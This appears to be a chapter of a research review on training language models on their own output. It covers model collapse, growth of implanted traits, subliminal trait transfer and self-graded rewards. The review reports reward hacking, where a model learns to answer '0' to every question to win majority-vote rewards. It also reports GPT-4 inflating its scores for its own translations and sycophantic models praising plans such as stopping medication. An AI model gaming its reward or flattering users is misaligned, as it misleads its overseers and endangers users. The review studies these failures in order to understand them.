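### Why a small generated share can still do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion from linear regression. In their setting, the generated labels follow a slightly wrong rule, and collecting more of them doesn't make the rule any better. In the single-number example, suppose that a share p of the data centres on w + b instead of w. The pooled average then approaches w + pb, and its squared error approaches p²b² however large the data set becomes. For regression with n examples in total, they find that when n is large compared with d,

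test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where c² measures the mismatch between the generated labels and the real ones. More data reduce the first term but not the second, so the error stops improving at p²c².

According to the paper, a generated share as small as 1% can have this effect, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with a figure of 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, because any fixed share sets a floor, but the floor of a smaller share starts to matter only with more data. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 10% share sets a floor of 0.01, which equals the ordinary noise term at 100 examples per input. A 1% share sets a floor of 0.0001, which equals the noise term only at 10,000 examples per input. A developer with less data than that would hardly notice the generated 1%.

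The two groups disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit over the rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that stops falling as the data set grows. A model can easily meet the second definition without meeting the first.

The two proofs also make different assumptions about the generator's mistakes. The accumulation proof assumes that every mistake comes from random noise, so larger batches would reduce the errors towards zero. The strong collapse proof assumes a permanent mismatch between generated and real data. As with wrong answers in instruction data, scattered mistakes can cancel out but consistent ones persist. A generator makes consistent mistakes if it is too small for its task or always picks the most probable phrasing.

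Giving the real examples more weight doesn't solve the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues show that as the data set grows, the best weight for the mismatched generated examples falls to zero, which amounts to throwing them away.

Their evidence from language models is less conclusive than the theory. They had GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, write children's stories, and mixed these with the stories it had been trained on. Moderate shares of generated stories slowed the improvement from more training text. The improvement had not yet levelled off, though the researchers expected it to.

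The degree of mismatch also depends on how a model produces the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined larger-scale training from scratch with a single round of generated data. Adding rephrased human text could help substantially, but textbook-style passages generated without a source text often made performance worse, even when a large proportion of the training data was natural text. Rephrasing probably works better because it ties each passage to a human source, which keeps c² small.

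### Removing noise and forgetting signal

In the accumulation proof, every round adds noise, but retraining can also remove noise, which would explain why some loops improve before they decline. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression with more input variables than examples, where many solutions fit the training data perfectly. The first model is trained on noisy labels. Each later model is the smallest solution that fits a fresh set of examples labelled by the previous model, with no noise added.

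A set of n examples can determine a solution in only n directions, so each refit keeps the part of the old solution in those directions and drops the rest. The noise is spread about equally across all directions, so with twice as many inputs as examples, each round removes about half of its squared error. The signal, meaning the true relationship, survives much better if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because almost any set of examples captures that direction. If the inputs vary 25 times as much there as elsewhere, each round preserves 25/26 of the signal, about 96%.

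In general, let s be that ratio of variances, r² the squared size of the true solution, and τ the number of inputs per example minus 1. The error from forgetting after t rounds of self-training is then

r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²,

while the noise error shrinks by a factor of about 1 + τ per round. The table gives both for s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and a noise variance of 4.

| Rounds of self-training | Noise error | Forgetting error | Total |
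|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 7.87 | 7.89 |

In this example, the model is best after three rounds. It is still better than the original after ten, but much worse after twenty. The total error eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. With a stronger signal, the best stopping point comes later. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the error does not dip like this. Wu and colleagues also give a method for estimating the best round from the training data.

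The paper tests its theory only on simulated data, and the theory's assumptions favour self-training. It assumes that noise enters once, in the original labels, whereas a language model that samples its answers at random adds new noise in every round. The theory also describes a loop that replaces its data. Still, developers could test its prediction that a loop will preserve what the data support strongly and lose what they support weakly.

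Luo and colleagues saw something like this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used a language model to tag the skills needed for each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, then estimated the Llama model's mastery of each skill. After training on accumulated generated data, the Llama model was better at some skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and worse at some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. No expert checked the skill tags, so these estimates are rough.

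### When a generator sees its own text again

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study whether a generator can learn to produce valid text at all if its own output keeps returning as training examples. In *Language Generation with Replay*, they use a formal game with no neural networks or probabilities, in which a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals a valid string in each round. The generator responds with a string, and it succeeds if, from some round onwards, every string it produces is valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also show the generator any string the generator produced earlier, even an invalid one.

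Suppose the generator produced "aab" in round 3 and sees "aab" again in round 7. It can't tell whether the string belongs to the language or the adversary is just repeating the generator's output. The generator could ignore every string it has already produced, but then it would learn nothing more about the language if the adversary showed it only those strings.

The effect of replay depends on how strong a guarantee the generator must meet. In the table, a collection is countable if its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.

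| Guarantee | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
| Uniform: a fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection | None, and the number of examples stays the same |
| Non-uniform: the number may depend on the language | None for finite collections, but some countable ones become impossible |
| In the limit: the number may also depend on the order of the examples | None for countable collections, but some larger ones become impossible |
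| Proper, in the limit: the generator must name a whole language that lies inside the true one | Even some finite collections become impossible |

The uniform guarantee still holds because the generator can restrict its output until it has seen enough different examples, which keeps its own recycled outputs from crowding out information. Proper generation is the most fragile because once the generator names a language that is too broad, the adversary can use any of that language's invalid strings for the rest of the game.

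Racca and colleagues compare their successful strategies to data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. The developer of a closed-loop pipeline has an easier task than the generator in the game, because the pipeline can record where every example came from. The developer can use those records, which text collected from the web lacks, to remove all the echoes and return to the ordinary game. The theory concerns the worst case and eventual success, so it doesn't estimate how much accuracy or variety a real model would lose.

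### Replacing, mixing and accumulating in language models

Researchers have tested all three ways of handling real data in language models, but mostly in small ones and over few rounds.

| Recipe | Test | Model size (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | Worse than the first model |
| Replace | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 9–125 million | Error rises with each round |
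| Mix in 10% real data | Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | Slightly worse |
| Mix at various fixed shares, one round | Dohmatob and colleagues | 124 million | Slower improvement from more data |
| Accumulate | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 9–125 million | Error level or falling |
| Accumulate, five rounds | Luo and colleagues | 1.7–8 billion | Better than the starting model, worse than human data alone |

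The most consistent evidence is against replacing real data with generated data. No general safe percentage has emerged for mixing the two. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that mixing is safe only while the generated share stays below a limit that varies with the task.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues most resembles instruction tuning. They used five open models and started from human-written problems. In each round, the current model wrote new tasks, an outside model (GPT-5-mini) checked and standardised the answers, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on everything collected so far. Training on the human data alone raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the model. With five rounds of Self-Instruct tasks added, the gain was only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The differences are small, about as large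 as the variation between repeated runs on a single benchmark, but all five models gained less when the generated tasks were added.

Better-chosen tasks reversed the result. The researchers' method, KITE, has the model write problems that target its weak skills and keeps those on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately. KITE beat training on the human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and one model kept improving through nine rounds, by smaller and smaller amounts. Because GPT-5-mini checked the answers, some of the gain may have come from that model's knowledge. The experiment tests whether a model can write useful questions for itself, but provides little evidence about whether it can learn from its own answers.

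Sampling error probably explains little of the degradation in loops this short. A bell curve refitted five times to 52,445 of its own samples, one for each Self-Instruct instruction, would lose about 0.01% of its variance. Noticeable damage within five rounds must therefore have other causes, such as wrong answers, narrow generation methods or a lasting mismatch with the real data. Rare tasks are the exception, because a task that occurs only once in the data can vanish in the first round, however large the data set is.

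Instruction-tuning loops also have protections that the simplest theories omit. Developers can easily keep their old data, most pipelines filter what they generate, and Self-Instruct placed six human-written tasks in every prompt. But the accumulation experiments by Gerstgrasser et al. and Luo et al. trained a fresh model in each round, so a bad round could affect later ones only through the data. In other loops, each model also inherits the previous model's weights, which *SIGMA* (2026) describes as closer to real self-consuming pipelines. Neither experiment shows whether keeping the original data would be enough to protect a model that continues training from the previous round's weights.

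## Do a model's habits and biases grow when it trains on its own output?

A model's habits usually persist or fade when it only imitates its own output. They grow when something pushes the model in the same direction every round, such as a constant preference for its newest answers. In the broadest test, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models seven traits and tracked them through repeated retraining. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

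Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain flattery. After several rounds of training on its own output, the share might fall to 2% (decay), stay at 10% (persistence) or rise to 40% (amplification). Before 2026, both theory and experiments suggested that amplification was the normal result.

### Why theory predicts growth

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, borrowed a theory that cognitive scientists use to explain how human languages change. In iterated learning, each learner studies examples from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, which gives the probability of each possible habit h before the learner sees any examples d. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule,

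P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × P₀(h),

where P₀(h) is the prior and p(d | h) is the probability of the examples if the habit is h. The learner adopts the most probable habit and writes new examples that follow it. Because each learner combines the evidence with the same prior, the prior's influence builds up. Ren and colleagues prove that the chain eventually settles on a habit at a peak of the prior. A filter that rules out some habits changes the result, because the chain then settles on a peak among those that remain.

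The proof assumes that learners always adopt the most probable habit. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) discusses an older theorem about learners that instead choose at random in proportion to the probabilities. According to that theorem, the chain reproduces the prior without exaggerating it, so a habit with a prior of 60% appears 60% of the time. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on this result, using 100 chains of GPT-4 prompts to reveal GPT-4's priors about matters such as men's lifespans.

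Language models can behave in either way, depending on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each word with the probability it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the more probable words, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. If a habit depends on a choice between two words, a temperature of T changes the odds to

new odds = old odds^(1/T).

Suppose each new model copies its training data perfectly and the sampling temperature is 0.8. A 60% preference for one word grows to 98% in ten rounds, even though no one selected for it. At a temperature of 1, the preference stays at 60% on average.

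### Political bias in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested political bias in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. As in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, each model continued the articles block by block, and the next model trained on the continuations. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of each generated article.

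Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles, peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. About 35% of the articles were centrist throughout, so almost none leaned left at the peak.

Real data reversed this trend. When every round included a random 10% of the original articles, only 41.9% of the tenth generation's articles leaned right. Accumulating all the data gave 42.7%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bias can grow even when real data prevent model collapse. They base this on a second experiment, in which they trained GPT-2 only on centrist articles. The centrist share of its output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% despite the 10% of real data. But the real articles were all centrist and also pushed the output towards the centre, so the experiment shows that real data can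 pass on their own bias.

The measurements have weaknesses too. GPT-2 always output the most probable next word, which exaggerates small preferences. The later articles were largely incoherent, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably. One example from the first fine-tuned model repeats the same sentences about immigration many times. The classifier rated it centrist with 99.6% confidence, but the researchers judged that it had moved to the right.

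Wang and colleagues also simulated bias growth without sampling error. In each round, they fitted a curve to 100,000 numbers drawn from the previous curve, giving more weight to numbers that were more probable under it. If the weights are proportional to those probabilities, each round squares the curve and rescales it, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The curve narrowed around the original bias, but stayed stable without the weights. The simulation shows what happens if training favours outputs that a model already makes more probable, but not whether language models are trained that way.

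### Self-bias without retraining

A bias can also grow while a model's weights stay fixed. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. The model keeps the new version only if it scores it higher than the old one. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true score.

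One test used translations from Yoruba into English. A perfect translation scored 0, and errors lowered the score to a minimum of −25. A graduate student rated 50 translations from each model before refinement and 50 after ten steps. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human ratings showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 raised its score for a sentence about diabetic mice from −11 to 0 in two revisions, while the human score was −11 before and after.

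Part of this increase comes from the rule for keeping revisions, which never lets the model's own score go down. If the true quality stays the same, every accepted revision widens the gap between score and quality. Even random scoring mistakes would have this effect, because the model keeps the versions it happens to overrate. The translations did improve when the feedback came from a separate program that had a human reference translation.

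### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues tested whether seven traits grow without that kind of selection: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), misanthropy, harmful financial advice (which they call "misalignment"), and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA.

Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of generated examples showing one trait. This seed model answered new prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on the answers. That copy then wrote the next training set, and so on. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth round or later.

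In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates answers, amplification was rare and depended on small details. The luck trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it faded almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger training sets made traits persist without growing. Bliss stayed steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in another test it lasted at least 20 rounds.

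The researchers also trained models on free-form documents, to imitate how generated text on the web might enter future training data. They tested three traits in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Amplification appeared in 12 of 270 runs, or about 4%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the bliss and misalignment traits grew with 30 documents per round but persisted or faded with 50. A likely reason is that a batch of 30 can contain unusually strong examples by chance.

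To test whether the growth was repeatable, Roe and colleagues reran cases of amplification in supervised fine-tuning with new random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in sampling and training. When they reused the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, mostly for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in only 1 of 170. The second result overstates how fragile amplification is, because many of the retrained seed models never properly acquired the trait. For hopelessness, two extra examples could change a seed model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly.

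Amplification usually made the answers less coherent. Models with the luck trait ended up writing strings of emojis, and those with the hopelessness trait repeated apologies. A developer would notice such failures quickly. Sycophancy was an exception, because some sycophantic models still wrote fluent answers praising dangerous plans, such as stopping medication.

### Why preference training can keep pushing

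The reliable cases came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For each pair, training tries to increase

β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))].

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability at the start of the round. The formula compares how much more probable each answer has become. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

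Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original, to represent users who always prefer a provider's latest model. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings, often while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Restarting each round from the original weights removed most of the growth.

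| Training method | Restart from the original weights | Continue from the previous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | Rare, depends on small details | Similar pattern for hopelessness |
| Imitating documents | 12 of 270 runs | No clear case in a 4-billion-parameter model |
| DPO | Mostly no growth | Strong for luck and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, very slight for misalignment |

Continued weights were therefore not enough on their own to cause reliable growth. A simple model helps explain why the combination with DPO matters. Let D be the amount by which the log-odds of a trait (the logarithm of its odds) exceed those in the original model. The newest model's answers show more of the trait than the original's, and the contrast grows with D. Suppose that one round of DPO adds kD to the log-odds of whatever weights it starts from. Then

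continued weights: new D = D + kD

restarted weights: new D = kD.

The trait grows for any positive k with continued weights, but only for k above 1 with restarted weights, meaning that a single round adds more than all the previous rounds combined. For example, if k = 0.5 and a trait appears in 10% of the original model's answers and 15% of the seed model's, then after five more rounds it appears in 79% of answers with continued weights but is back to about 10% with restarts.

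Imitation does not push a model to show a trait more often. A model that continues training on its own answers already produces the trait as often as it appears in the training data, so the trait's frequency only drifts at random. A model restarted each round has to relearn the trait and may do so imperfectly.

The β penalty doesn't prevent the growth under DPO, because it penalizes distance only from the weights at the start of each round, so every round can move the model further. The trait also grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of from the original model. In one restarted DPO setup, with large training sets and a constant learning rate, the trait grew at first but stopped growing after the second round.

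### How far the results reach

Roe and colleagues tested imitation in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their main DPO results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model. The training sets were also small, with no more than about a thousand examples in most tests. Twelve questions and one model as judge give only a rough measure of a trait. The 15-point threshold can also miss slow growth, because a trait that gained two points per round would take eight rounds to reach it.

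Implanted traits may also behave differently from a model's own biases. In iterated learning, a chain of learners moves towards the learners' prior. If each round trains a fresh copy of the original model, an implanted trait that was rare in that model should therefore fade, but a bias the model already had could still grow, because every copy starts with it.

Guo and colleagues found evidence of this in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model trained on 50,000 generated passages per round for ten rounds, always restarting from the original weights. Word forms still became more regular in English, German and Turkish, the kind of change in which "dreamed" gradually replaces "dreamt". The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and dropped the least probable words. These settings probably explain part of the change, and restarting from the original weights can't remove their effect.

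A trend can also reverse. In their experiment, a measure of how closely sentence structure followed meaning rose to 0.47 in the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on comprehension tasks prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

Roe and colleagues trained on unselected answers in their imitation experiments, but most pipelines select answers with an evaluator. An evaluator that accepts answers with a trait 20% more often than other answers multiplies the trait's odds by 1.2 per round. If each new model copies its training data faithfully, a trait found in 10% of answers reaches 41% after ten rounds. Restarting from fresh weights protects against changes that build up in the weights, but it doesn't stop this growth, because the selected data carry the trait into the new model. A developer therefore also needs to check which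 traits the evaluator favours.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model may pick up a trait from its teacher even when every visible sign of that trait has been removed from the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and separators, and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student sometimes named the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

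The trait reaches the student through small patterns in the teacher's choice of numbers. A filter for words about animals has nothing to remove, and reading the examples one by one wouldn't help. According to Nief and colleagues, other researchers eliminated the effect by leaving out of training the tokens on which the teacher and student made different predictions.

The effect is fragile, however. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. It was strongest at intermediate values of rank, the setting that determines how many weights LoRA adds, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights. Many developers use LoRA, so they can't rule the effect out. The experiments also cover only one transfer from teacher to student, so they do not show that a hidden trait grows over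 several rounds.

The trait may also show up only in the context where the student learned it. In one test, the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the share reached 50.4% when the test used the system prompt from training (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). With no system prompt, the share never exceeded 13.1%, so a developer testing that way could easily have missed the trait.

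## What happens when a model grades its own answers?

A model can grade its own attempts at a question by majority vote, rewarding those that match its most common answer. Training on these grades often helps at first, because the most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt. With enough training, the model may learn to earn the reward without solving the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered "0" to unrelated science problems and received full reward because all its attempts agreed. In other measurements, however, majority-vote training changed a model in almost the same direction as training on verified answers. The outcome depends largely on whether the model's mistakes vary from question to question or follow a common pattern.

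### Votes, confidence and self-judging

With a majority-vote reward, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program treats the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A confidence reward uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token as it writes. One version, self-certainty, measures how far those probabilities are from an even spread and averages the result over the answer. In self-judging, the model reads its own answer and gives a verdict or a score.

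Developers use these signals when they have many questions but no answers to check against. All three come from the same weights that produced the answer, so the same error can affect both the answer and its grade. Running a program, by contrast, brings in information from outside the model.

### When a popular wrong answer wins the vote

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.35 and one popular wrong answer with probability 0.45, while many rare answers share the remaining 0.20. If the model makes enough attempts, the popular wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward. For illustration, suppose each round of training multiplies the winner's probability by 1.5 and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

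| Round | Popular wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% |
| 2 | 65% | 22% |
| 5 | 86% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% |

If the right answer starts at 45% and the wrong one at 35%, the two columns swap, and the right answer reaches 98% after ten rounds. A vote over enough attempts therefore accepts the right answer when it is the model's most common answer and rejects it otherwise. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 70 questions out of 100, and single attempts are right half the time. Training the model towards its most common answer to each question would raise accuracy from 50% to 70%, but it would also make the model give the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 30 questions.

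Votes with fewer attempts are less predictable. With 16 attempts, the wrong answer in the example wins about 62% of votes, the right one wins 28%, and the two tie in the remaining 10%. If the right answer won the first round by luck, it would move ahead, 45% to 38%. Real training takes much smaller steps, so luck tends to average out and the answer that starts ahead usually widens its lead.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove a general version of this result. If π is the probability of the leading answer, their analysis implies that a training step of size η raises the logarithm of π by about

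η × π × [(1 − π)² + the sum of the squares of the other answers' probabilities].

This is positive whenever π is below 1, so the leading answer keeps gaining until it is the only one left. The published proof relies only on π rising and never exceeding 1, so it leaves open the possibility that π levels off below 1, which the formula rules out.

The result holds when training covers a single question, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, the most likely answer wins every vote, and the penalty for drifting from the original model is small. In this one-question model, with a penalty of weight λ, training can multiply the leading answer's original odds by at most e^(1/λ). With λ = 1, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 69%, but so would a right answer that started in the lead. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 in their own training, which by this calculation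 gives practically no protection.

Real language models don't meet the theory's assumption of separate scores, because they use the same weights for every question. What a model learns from the vote on one question therefore changes its answers to others, which can make the outcome much worse or much better than the theory predicts.

### From early gains to the same answer everywhere

In 2025, Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote training could produce early gains followed by collapse. Rahman and colleagues compared several models on 1,024 training questions, using verified answers, a majority vote among 16 attempts, or self-certainty as the reward. Under majority vote, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra mathematical training, improved on both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct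 got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, after about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

The paper includes two of Qwen2.5-3B's answers from step 846. One question asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water, and the other asked for the top speed of a wheel turning against friction. The model's working reached the right results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both questions and received the full reward of 1 each time. Two examples aren't enough to establish how often this happened, though Rahman and colleagues describe the model as converging on a single output.

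The one-question theory doesn't explain this failure. It predicts that the model will settle on a separate early favourite for each question, and 0 is an unlikely favourite for a question about the mass of sugar. But because the same weights handle every question, the model can learn a shortcut that works on all of them. A model that tries to solve each problem loses some reward whenever its attempts disagree, while one that always answers 0 gets full reward on every question. If the reward depended on verified answers, always answering 0 would be rewarded only on the few questions whose answer really is 0. Zhang and colleagues had described this shortcut as a hypothetical danger the year before.

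The model could evidently still solve both problems, but the majority vote counted only final answers. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward that also uses the steps leading to the answer. At each step of a solution, their method checks whether the model already assigns its eventual answer a higher probability than the rival answers from its other attempts. In correct solutions to MMLU questions, the model favoured its final answer at 82% of steps on average, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. During training, the reward agreed with the true answers more steadily than majority vote did.

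However, the final scores barely differed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with the new reward, 67.8% with majority vote and 67.4% with a standard method using verified answers. The largest gap is four problems. The paper proves that majority voting can collapse, but it worked well in these runs, where all the models trained for only one pass through the data.

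### Why wrong votes can still push in the right direction

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how majority-vote training can succeed despite wrong labels. Training computes a gradient for each question, which is the direction to change the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. It then adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and changes the weights once. In the batches they examined, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and nearly all of the change came from the other questions' gradients.

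Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base on which the model's majority answer was wrong. The combined update still raised the expected verified reward on 82% of them. Useful changes, such as more careful algebra, help with many questions, so they add up across the batch. A wrong label usually pushes the model in a direction specific to that question, so the effects of wrong labels largely cancel.

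Their theory puts this in numbers. Let ε be the share of questions with wrong labels and B the batch size. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between two questions' correct gradients, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and let ρ_e be the same average for the errors. If the errors are as large as the correct gradients, the sideways part of the update, R, compared with the correct update, is given by

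R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

The table converts R into the angle between the majority-vote update and the correct update when ε = 40%. It uses ρ_g = 0.022, the alignment that Wilson and colleagues measured in the untrained model on questions where the majority was right.

| Questions per batch | Errors unrelated to each other | Errors as aligned as the correct gradients |
|---|---|---|
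| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 2,560 | 5° | 22° |

The effect of unrelated errors shrinks as the batch grows, but shared errors leave an angle of about 22° no matter how large the batch gets. Consistent mistakes in instruction data persist in a similar way.

The measurements support the theory. Wilson and colleagues stored gradients for every response from five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then calculated the update each kind of reward would have produced from the same responses. Two updates based on verified answers differ if they come from different questions, so they corrected for that variation. After correction, a score of 1 means that a reward moves the model in the same direction as verified answers on average, and a negative score means that it moves the model away from that direction. On every model, majority vote scored between 0.997 and 1.013,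 which is 1 within the margin of error. The next table compares rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Match with the verified direction |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| Verified, with 20% of rewards flipped at random | 1.01 |
| Verified, with 20% flipped according to answer length | 0.29 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 |
| Answer length alone | −0.42 |

The two sets of flipped rewards were wrong equally often. The length rule took the reward from the longest correct answers and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones, so all its errors favoured shorter answers. Self-certainty has a milder version of the same fault, because it favours confident writing on every question.

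What a model learns from one question can also affect its answers to others, which the one-question theory excludes. In an earlier experiment by Zuo and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Majority accuracy couldn't have improved if training had only reinforced the answer that was most common early on for each question.

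Training that matches verified training at each step can still end with a different result. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and by 26.2 with verified training. The gap was wider for the majority answer over 64 attempts, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with verified training. A larger batch didn't clearly close the gap. Across nine consecutive steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so they were pushing slightly in the same direction.

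Twenty steps are also far too few to test the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw after 500. The two results are consistent if the model's errors become more alike as training continues. A habit of answering 0 would be the extreme case, because every question would push the weights in the same direction. Nobody has published measurements of the gradients during such a collapse, so this explanation is likely but not established. The training runs also used a Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

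### Strict self-checking before training

A model can also grade its answers before any training starts and learn only from those that pass. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested this on Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason. They took about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 coding questions, and discarded the answers that came with them. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and put every solution through three checks:

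- It guessed the question from the solution alone, then judged whether the guess matched the real question.
- It looked for factual and logical errors.
- It judged whether the solution was correct.

The model repeated each check five times, and a solution entered the training set only if all 15 verdicts were passes. The next table gives the resulting gains in percentage points, averaged over two held-out benchmarks per subject.

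| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives larger figures for the 4-billion-parameter model, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, because it adds together the gains on the two benchmarks.

Filtering mattered most for code. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on both coding benchmarks, while the best filtered sets raised them by 4.2 and 6.7 points. In mathematics, a simpler filter that checked only whether each solution was correct raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full procedure. Lee and Liang attribute the difference to the full procedure's variety of checks. But the full procedure also required 15 favourable verdicts rather than five, so some of the difference may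 come from the number of verdicts.

Requiring unanimous verdicts works well against random misjudgements but does nothing about consistent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of a model's solutions are wrong and that each verdict passes a right solution 95% of the time. A tenth of the wrong solutions always pass, and each verdict passes the others half the time. The accepted set then changes as follows.

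| Verdicts required | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Errors in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 55% | 28% |
| 5 | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| 15 | 46% | 10% | 13% |
| 50 | 8% | 10% | 46% |

The first few verdicts remove most of the errors. After that, the filter mainly discards correct solutions, while convincing but wrong ones keep passing. Stricter checking also leaves less training data, and it sometimes left too little when Lee and Liang generated few solutions per question. Their best mathematics result combined the most solutions with the strictest checks.

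The experiment covers one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue if the improved model graded its own next batch of answers. Lee and Liang also used some outside information, because they chose which version of each trained model to keep by testing on benchmarks with known answers.

### Model judges in repeated loops

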